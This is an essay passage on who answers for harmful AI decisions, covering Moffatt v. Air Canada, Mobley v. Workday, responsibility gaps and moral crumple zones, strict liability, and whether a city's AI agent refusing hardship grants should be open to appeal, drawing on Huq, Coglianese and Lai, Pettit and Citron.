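Companies have less immunity, and courts have so far not let them blame their software. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site said the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

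In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was "responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this, held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt won about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, some 15 months after his flight. The ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would also apply to a more capable AI agent.

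Mobley v. Workday is about whether the supplier can be liable too. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023 after more than 100 rejections, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. The tools he describes score, rank and sometimes reject applicants, so they are closer to scoring models than to AI agents.

The judge, Rita Lin, ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it could be the employers' "agent", since they had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing applicants to it, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of someone who acts on another's behalf, and refers to Workday the company, not its software. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated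 Litigation* (2026) explains that the ruling rested partly on a wish to avoid loopholes. Otherwise an employer might say that the software had made the decision, while the supplier said that it was not the employer.

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim go ahead on behalf of a nationwide group because Workday's recommendation system amounted to a "unified policy", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The Walmart workers had failed for lack of such a policy, although Mobley had a lower standard to meet at this stage. Workday can still ask the court to break up the group once both sides have exchanged evidence (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The group may include hundreds of millions of people, but Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", according to Mealey's' *Judge Certifies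 Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*.

The case has moved slowly since then. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* sums up the effect of a March 2026 order as "not much, carry on". In June the court allowed claims under California law by people who live and applied for work outside the state, because they alleged that Workday ran the tools from its California headquarters. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the court also held that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination, even if the employer would not be. The court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminated against anyone.

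California's legislature has dealt with the Air Canada defence more directly. Since January 2026, a defendant in a California lawsuit who developed or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The person suing still has to prove the rest of her case.

Attributing a decision to a company helps the person affected only if the company has committed a legal wrong. Moffatt relied on the rules about careless misstatements, and Mobley relied on discrimination law. If a bank's AI agent mistakes a customer for a fraudster and closes her account, the bank may not have made a careless misstatement or discriminated against her. If the contract lets the bank close accounts with notice, the bank can accept full responsibility for the decision and still owe her nothing.

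### Is anyone to blame?

Some philosophers think AI agents create a problem that these rulings do not solve. We usually blame people for harm they chose or could have prevented. The agent chose to refuse the woman, but punishing it would be pointless. The clerk who runs it did not choose that outcome and could not have predicted it, and nobody at the company that built the model knew about her. In 2004 Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" and argued that it arises when machines learn to behave in ways their makers cannot predict.

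The argument leaves out the people who deployed the agent. The director could not have predicted this particular refusal, but if tests showed that 3% of decisions were wrong refusals, she knew that 100,000 decisions a year would include about 3,000 of them. She also knew that the people wrongly refused could not appeal. We hold manufacturers responsible for defects they could predict only as a percentage, and there is no obvious reason to treat her differently.

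A narrower gap remains if the city tests the agent thoroughly and fixes the faults it finds, but the agent then fails in a way nobody had reason to expect. Perhaps no one deserves blame in that case, but someone can still pay for the harm.

Robodebt should also make us cautious about blaming AI for the accountability gap, though an AI agent would give officials one more excuse. Robodebt's software behaved predictably, yet the senior officials behind it mostly escaped punishment because they had left or because investigators could not use the evidence.

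Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the nearest human can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the technology and the company behind it. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they accused the safety driver of watching a television programme on her phone, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She may well have been at fault, but Uber had given her a job that required her to stay alert for hours while doing almost nothing.

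The hardship fund's clerk is in a similar position if she has 90 seconds to approve each refusal. Her signature makes her easy to blame, although the city decided how much time she had. The Post Office did something similar to its sub-postmasters when it held them responsible for Horizon's false shortfalls. The Robodebt code of conduct inquiry, however, concentrated on senior staff.

### Would a named official or automatic payment close the gap?

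Australia's new disability support law makes the agency's chief executive answerable for everything its software decides. This gives people somebody to hold responsible, and gives that person a reason to check the software. But the departments behind Robodebt also had heads, and the Australian Public Service Commission could not sanction the two former agency heads who had breached the code of conduct. According to the Commission's figures, those two accounted for 25 of the 97 breaches, and ten managers and senior executives below agency-head level accounted for the other 72. A named official can also become a crumple zone if she has to answer for more decisions than she can realistically control.

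Strict liability would make the deployer pay for every wrong refusal, even if nobody had been careless. The woman would not have to prove fault or identify who was to blame, but she would still have to show that the refusal was wrong, which is hard when the law allows several outcomes.

Strict liability may also fail to make the city more careful. Suppose that reviewing the fund's refusals properly costs $250,000 a year and finds 1,000 people who were wrongly refused. The city then owes each of them $4,000, so the review costs it $4.25 million. If the city skips the review and only a tenth of those people later win $4,000 in compensation, it pays $400,000. The review would be cheaper only if each successful claimant received more than $42,500. Courts sometimes award punitive damages well above a person's loss, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 1981 that cities do not have to pay them in federal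 civil rights cases.

This calculation is too cynical for some cities, because many officials do care about treating people fairly. But even an agency that wants to comply may lack the staff. Dutch courts had ordered the benefits office to pay penalties when it missed deadlines for compensating parents. In June 2026 the Council of State stopped imposing these penalties after finding that decisions on actual losses had completely stalled and that very high penalties were not speeding them up. Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* reports that a lower court refused to follow, because without a penalty parents would have no way to enforce a ruling. The lower court set penalties of €50 a day, up to €15,000, if the office missed a new deadline. Both courts have a point, since money alone does not produce trained staff, but an agency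 that pays nothing for delay has less reason to hire them.

For private software, the EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closest to strict liability. It treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim from the manufacturer for injury, damaged property or lost data without proving carelessness, but not for a purely financial loss such as a refused loan or benefit.

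### The month when the rent was due

Suppose the woman borrows $600 to pay her rent in June, and the lender charges $15 per $100 every two weeks. If she keeps renewing the loan for a year, she pays $2,340 in charges and still owes the $600. If the city then pays her the missing $600 with ordinary interest at 5%, she gets an extra $30. A court could award her the full cost of the loan, but she would have to prove that the refusal caused it. The first Robodebt settlement based compensation on something like ordinary interest.

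If she could not borrow, she may have lost the flat. A court that rules in her favour two years later can award her money, but it will not normally evict the new tenant.

The Dutch mother whose children won their case against the state in November 2026 eventually received €197,092. According to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, she said that all of it went to debts and that she had twice lost her home, which the state did not dispute. The authorities took part of her wages from 2017 until 2022. By the time the court ruled, two of her three children were adults.

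## Can it be right to make an AI agent's decision final?

Money seldom makes up for a wrong refusal once someone has lost her home, so a city that wants to abolish appeals against its AI agent needs a strong reason. Several legal scholars have argued that software can decide more accurately than officials, and that human review can make the software's decisions worse. If so, an appeal could do more harm than good. But most of them were writing about models that predict a measurable outcome, not AI agents that read letters and choose among several lawful answers.

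### The case for trusting the software

The law professors Cary Coglianese and David Lehr made an early version of this argument in 2017. According to a summary on Oxford Law Blogs (2017), algorithms could decide claims for benefits and licences much faster and more accurately than officials, and perhaps with less bias. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) emphasises that officials can decide badly because they get tired, forget things and look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. Agencies should therefore compare software with their actual officials, not with ideal ones. *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) treats human decision-making as a kind of algorithm, so that the question becomes which kind works better.

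Some of the best evidence comes from bail decisions, which judges make partly by predicting how people will behave if released before trial. A model can make the same prediction. Coglianese and Lai cite research by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who estimated that a model could cut pretrial jailing by up to 42% without increasing crime. The potential gain over the strictest judges was larger. According to the Blog of the APA's *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), those judges could have prevented just as much crime while jailing only 48.2% as many people, because they were also strict with people who posed little risk.

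Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, adds that algorithms can remove noise, which is unwanted variation between decisions in similar cases. The 46-point gap between generous and strict disability judges shows how much noise people can produce. An appeal to such a judge may just give the applicant another decision that depends on who makes it.

Software could also reduce the need for discretion. Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, gives the example of a 1960 US rule that barred airline pilots from flying once they turned 60, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. But many older pilots were healthier than their younger colleagues. A system that weighed each pilot's medical record would wrongly ground fewer pilots, leaving fewer mistakes for an appeal to correct.

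Appeals also cost money. If 2,000 applicants to the hardship fund appealed each year and each hearing cost $1,500, the city would spend $3 million, enough for 5,000 monthly grants at the $600 maximum. If the fund has a fixed budget, the hearings would leave less money for other people in hardship.

These are good reasons to automate many decisions, but weaker reasons to make them final. The savings help people in hardship only if the city adds them to the grants. Agents that run on language models can also be noisy, granting an application on one run and refusing it on another. The bail research leaves open whether a city should use the same model to jail fewer people or to prevent more crime, and the city cannot decide this from the model's accuracy.

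A related limit, according to Coglianese and Lai, is that an agency must be able to state its goal with mathematical precision before it uses machine learning. They consider "fairness" and "reasonableness" too vague. Language models have partly removed this limit, since the city can give its agent the phrase "reasonable efforts" and get an answer. But the city still has no precise target for checking whether the answer was right.

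Coglianese and Lai defend removing officials from the first decision, but even the fully automated decisions they describe remain "subject only to judicial review", so courts outside the agency can still correct them.

### Can a second look make things worse?

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) challenges appeals more directly. Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, finds no general justification for giving people a right to a human decision.

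Huq begins with a case that seems to support such a right. An Arkansas woman named Catherine Taylor applied for federal housing assistance and failed an automated background check. An employee looked into the result and found that the system had flagged her by mistake. Huq accepts that human review helped Taylor, but argues that we should judge it by its effect on everyone. Reviewers also reverse correct decisions, and if they do this often enough, the total number of mistakes rises.

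Suppose 2,000 people appeal against refusals by the hardship fund, and the agent was wrong about 600 of them. A careful reviewer reverses 80% of the wrong refusals and 10% of the correct ones. That leaves 120 wrong refusals and creates 140 wrong awards, so mistakes fall from 600 to 260. A worse reviewer reverses half of the wrong refusals and a quarter of the correct ones. That leaves 300 wrong refusals and creates 350 wrong awards, or 650 mistakes in all. If every mistake counts equally, the city would have done better with no review than with the second reviewer.

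But the two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad. The worse reviewer still got 300 people the rent money they were owed, while also approving payments to 350 people who should have received nothing. A city could reasonably decide that this was worth it, especially if a wrong refusal can lead to eviction. It could also look for a better reviewer who has information the software lacks, as Taylor's reviewer did.

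Huq's evidence that people make algorithms' results worse is mixed. Several studies found that when probation officers overrode a risk score, predictions of reoffending became less accurate. This is a good reason not to let reviewers replace a prediction with a hunch. Huq's other main example is federal criminal sentencing, where the US Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that the sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then increased sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. But those judges were setting sentences, not hearing appeals, so the example supports limits on a reviewer's discretion more than it supports having no reviewer.

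Huq adds in Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do* that appeals can favour the better-off. If wealthy parents are more likely to contest a computer-generated exam grade, their children will win most of the corrections, including some they don't deserve. This is a serious objection to making people start an appeal themselves. It is less serious if the deployer must automatically send refusals to an outside reviewer, as Medicare Advantage insurers must when they uphold their own denials.

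Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The system as a whole should perform well by the standards of the best available technology, spread its mistakes fairly, and respect due process and privacy. Huq wants audits or an ombudsman to enforce this right, because individual complaints give a distorted picture of how a system performs. Coglianese's response in The Regulatory Review, *A Right to a Better Decision*, takes up the idea that people should have a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

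This right would have helped the 2,000 applicants whose telephone calls the agent overlooked, but it would do much less for Taylor. A background check that confuses one person in 10,000 with somebody else might pass any reasonable audit, and she would still be without housing assistance unless someone looked at her file.

Huq also argues that machines should not decide where there is nothing measurable to predict, or where the decision involves ethical or morally charged judgement. Both exclusions probably cover the question of whether a woman in debt made "reasonable efforts" to find help, so a city could not rely on Huq's argument to make its agent's refusals final.

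### What is someone owed if the refusal was right?

Philosophers who defend appeals often start from the idea that good decisions aren't enough. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit describes a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave is still unfree, because this treatment depends on the master's continuing goodwill. Pettit calls this domination, and argues that power over people is acceptable only if something, such as an effective way to contest decisions, forces whoever holds it to take their interests into account.

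Suppose the hardship fund's agent has paid a man $400 a month for two years and always treated him fairly. If nobody outside the city government can restore the payment after the agent cuts it, he still has reason to worry and to be careful about criticising the city. The agent has no wish to dominate him, but the officials who write its instructions can change them overnight. He is therefore at the mercy of the city, and the software makes the city's power easier to use.

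Every legal system eventually reaches a decision that nobody can appeal. Justice Robert Jackson remarked in 1953 that the US Supreme Court was infallible only because it was final. Even if finality means that courts dominate people too, adding a tribunal does more than move the problem, because it divides the power. The city writes the instructions, but the tribunal can overturn a refusal. The tribunal cannot go looking for people to refuse, so neither body can do what it likes to the man on its own.

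Voters can also remove a council if they dislike its agent, but elections give little protection to a small group. The 2,000 people who relied on telephone calls could not vote out a council in a large city, even if they knew about each other.

Other defenders of appeals argue that a person is owed reasons and a hearing. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Danielle Citron warned that programmers can change the law by accident when they turn it into code. In *The Automated Administrative State* (2021), Calo and Citron describe a Colorado benefits system that applied more than 900 rules the public never had a chance to comment on. It ended the health coverage of breast cancer patients under income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised. At a hearing, a patient can point out that the law sets no such limit. An accuracy test might miss the problem because the software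 was applying the rule as coded.

The philosopher Seth Lazar has argued that those who govern people through algorithms owe them an explanation. In his view, as *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) describes it, the explanation must be good enough for a reasonable person to judge whether the power over her is legitimate. An accurate prediction may not be enough. In one of Bell's examples, a model might predict what style of shoe people prefer from the fruit they buy for breakfast. If the fruit also predicted who would misuse a hardship grant, the city still could not decently refuse someone for buying grapefruit. An applicant needs to know the reason for a refusal before she can object that it is the wrong kind of reason.

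Abiri, whose own argument is about whether people accept decisions, cites research finding that people are more willing to accept an unwelcome decision if they get an explanation and a fair hearing. Huq notes that researchers have challenged the claim that fair treatment makes people more likely to obey the law afterwards. Valuing hearings because they calm people down is also dangerous, since a city could employ a sympathetic listener with no power to change anything, and applicants might go home happier but still unable to pay the rent. Abiri guards against this by requiring impartial review and an effective remedy.

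Huq doubts that a human hearing is always more dignified. A stranger may rank someone in minutes, air her failings in public or dislike her, so she may prefer an impersonal machine. Some people do, and a woman who has to explain her debts to an official she knows from church might be glad to deal with software. This is a reason to let her choose, but it doesn't justify taking the hearing away from everyone else.

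If an agent never made a mistake, there would be little need for appeals on factual questions, such as whether a person lived in the city, except to let her speak. But nobody can have a perfect record on whether she should receive $300 or $400 when the law allows both. In any case, people outside the city could trust a claim of perfect accuracy only if someone independent kept testing it, and appeals are one way to do that.

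### Could better management replace appeals?

Jerry Mashaw, who later criticised the Mathews test for neglecting dignity, argued in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974) that appeals were a poor way to make welfare decisions accurate, fair and prompt, because too few people appealed and their cases did not represent the rest. He thought agencies should owe people a good system of quality control, which would find mistakes in the files of those who never complained. Daniel Ho and colleagues have made a similar argument about AI, urging benefit agencies to test their systems on known cases.

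This view suits AI agents because a city can correct an agent for everyone at once, and it avoids some of Huq's worries about who appeals. Its weakness is that the agency usually runs its own quality control and may care more about getting a good score than an accurate one.

Ho has found an example of this at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, where staff lawyers checked a random 5–10% of judges' draft decisions for nearly 15 years. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (2019), Ho and colleagues analysed nearly 600,000 cases and found that the checks had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often a court reversed the board. The checks probably failed by design, because looking hard for errors would have lowered the accuracy score the board wanted to report. The judges were human, but a city could make the same mistake with AI agents. The researchers could tell that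 the checks weren't working partly because veterans could appeal to a court. If the board's decisions had been final, its own accuracy score might have been the only measure available.

Quality control and appeals also address different complaints. Huang and Grote distinguish between justifying a model's use across a population and contesting one decision. Those who built and deployed a model have to justify it, which experts can do by testing it. A person who contests a decision has to find the error in her own case. If the city tells her that its agent is right 97% of the time, it may have justified using the agent, but it hasn't shown that its decision about her was correct. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), therefore argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to system-wide regulation.

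Calo and Citron raise a further problem with relying on the agency. Legislatures give agencies power because they are supposed to have expertise and respond flexibly to complicated situations. An agency gives up these qualities when it hands its decisions to software it doesn't understand. Arkansas's home-care algorithm, which used fixed rules, reduced an amputee's care because the person had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked and had missed errors the claimants had found.

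This doesn't have to happen to every agency that automates. A city that tests its agent carefully could end up knowing more about its decisions than it did when caseworkers made them. Calo and Citron accept technology that strengthens an agency in this way. But expertise fades if nobody uses it. After ten years in which only the agent decided hardship claims, the city might have no one left who could recognise a bad refusal. Having staff hear appeals would keep at least a few people in practice.

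### What if there is no right answer to test against?

The camps disagree most clearly about discretion. Suppose the city shows one file to ten experienced officials, and seven would pay the applicant while three would refuse her. If the agent refuses her, it is hard to call that an error, because some competent officials would do the same.

A supporter of finality could say that an appeal is pointless when more than one choice is defensible, because the tribunal can only replace one such choice with another. This is a better argument for finality than any claim about accuracy, and it resembles the reason courts often leave discretionary decisions alone.

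Testing can still show, for example, whether the agent overlooks facts in a letter or awards $50 where officials would award $300 to $500. Caputo, writing about whether to delegate the governance of AI to AI systems, points out that courts face a similar problem with expert agencies. Judges who can't tell whether an agency reached the best answer can still check whether it gave its true reasons and considered the evidence.

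But the city cannot use these tests to decide whether to be more generous to people who have lost work or to people who are ill. Agreement with past officials would not show which choice is right either, because those officials may have been too harsh or have shared a prejudice. When one agent makes this kind of choice for every applicant, its preference is in effect a citywide rule that no council has voted on.

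An appeal can make that hidden rule public. If a tribunal hears from people who lost work and publishes its reasons for paying them more, the council can see what "serious hardship" has come to mean in practice and change the ordinance if it disagrees. The tribunal's choice may be no more correct than the agent's, but the public can see it and dispute it, which is hard to do when the choice is spread across thousands of final refusals sent in private letters.

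### Must the reviewer be human?

Solove and Matsumi (2024) think decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to weigh and may never be. They also warn that automated decisions rely too much on things that can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. This second objection applies less to an AI agent that reads letters, because it can consider information that can't be counted. But Solove and Matsumi are no more optimistic about human review, the usual remedy, because people often review an algorithm's output badly.

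Huq suggests that the demand for a human may be little more than an aesthetic preference, and that our children may find machine decisions ordinary. Humans are already involved in every system, since they choose its data and design. Huq argues that people really want a human to step in after the machine has dealt with their case. Some may just be hoping for mercy, which nobody has a right to.

Whether a person needs to review an agent's decision should depend on what went wrong. If a city's agent overlooked a telephone call, a different AI system could find the mistake as well as a person could, provided that it did not share the agent's blind spot. The system would also need to be independent of the city and able to change the result. A city employee with 90 seconds to read the file would be a worse reviewer.

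When a legislature leaves open who deserves help, it trusts someone to decide on the public's behalf. The public can question a tribunal member about her reasons, criticise them and press for someone with better judgement. A second model reviewing the agent's decision can also give reasons, but they may not be what led to its answer, and replacing that model returns the choice to whoever selects the next one. For now, these differences justify human review of the agent's value judgements, though they do not require a human to check every calculation.

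### Which decisions might be final?

An AI agent's favourable decision can safely be final only if it grants the whole request, harms nobody else and binds the deployer. An applicant who gets everything she asked for has nothing to appeal, but one who asked for $600 and received $300 may still be unable to pay the rent. A bar's licence to open late may keep the neighbours awake. And the Australian tax office sent Joseph Pintarich a favourable letter that it later disowned.

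**Trivial stakes.** Staff at an agency don't need a tribunal to review a chatbot that resets their passwords, an example from Coglianese and Lai. But small losses can add up. If a company's agent wrongly charges 10,000 customers $30 each, the company gains $300,000, and no customer has enough at stake to hire a lawyer. The charge may also cause a customer with $20 in her account to miss a bill. A cheap appeal makes more sense here than none, preferably one in which a single successful complaint leads to refunds for everyone affected.

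A deployer's ability to restore a suspended account within minutes helps only if somebody can make it do so. Restoring the account also doesn't recover what its owner lost in the meantime. An online seller whose account closes in the week before Christmas may get it back in January, after she has lost most of her year's sales. A fraud warning can remain in other companies' records even after the first company has withdrawn it.

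A decision may not need an appeal if the person has real alternatives. Someone refused by one bank, for example, can try another. This works if the organizations decide independently. Suppose ten employers each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in 10 million. If they all use the same software and it gives the same answer every time, the chance is 20%. In his lawsuit, Derek Mobley blames Workday's screening tools for his many rejections. The exception also rarely applies to government decisions, since the hardship applicant cannot apply to another city instead.

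In an emergency, a bank may need to freeze an account within seconds to stop a theft, and a government may need to distribute aid before it can hold hearings. In 2020 the pandemic forced the International Baccalaureate to cancel its final exams. The organisation estimated grades from coursework and past data, including data about each school, and students could not appeal against the predictive part. The emergency was a reason to cancel exams, but not to rule out reconsidering grades a few weeks later.

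A system that learned from the past is also least reliable in an emergency. Coglianese and Lai warn that a model can fail when circumstances differ from those in its data. In 2020, England's statistical method for A-level grades, which was not an AI agent, lowered nearly 40% of the grades that teachers had proposed. The government abandoned the method four days after students received their results, and let them use their teachers' grades. The case supports Huq's point that a change for everyone can do more good than thousands of separate appeals, but the government made that change only after a public outcry. An emergency can justify acting before a hearing, with a review soon afterwards.

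Making a decision final makes the most sense when people need a settled answer more than the best one, as in sport. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with cameras and tracking software in 2025, and players cannot challenge the calls. The software applies a rule to a physical fact, and players accept the arrangement when they enter the tournament. That year, during a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal, operators switched off part of the system by mistake, and the system missed a ball that had landed out. The umpire stopped play and ordered the players to replay the point.
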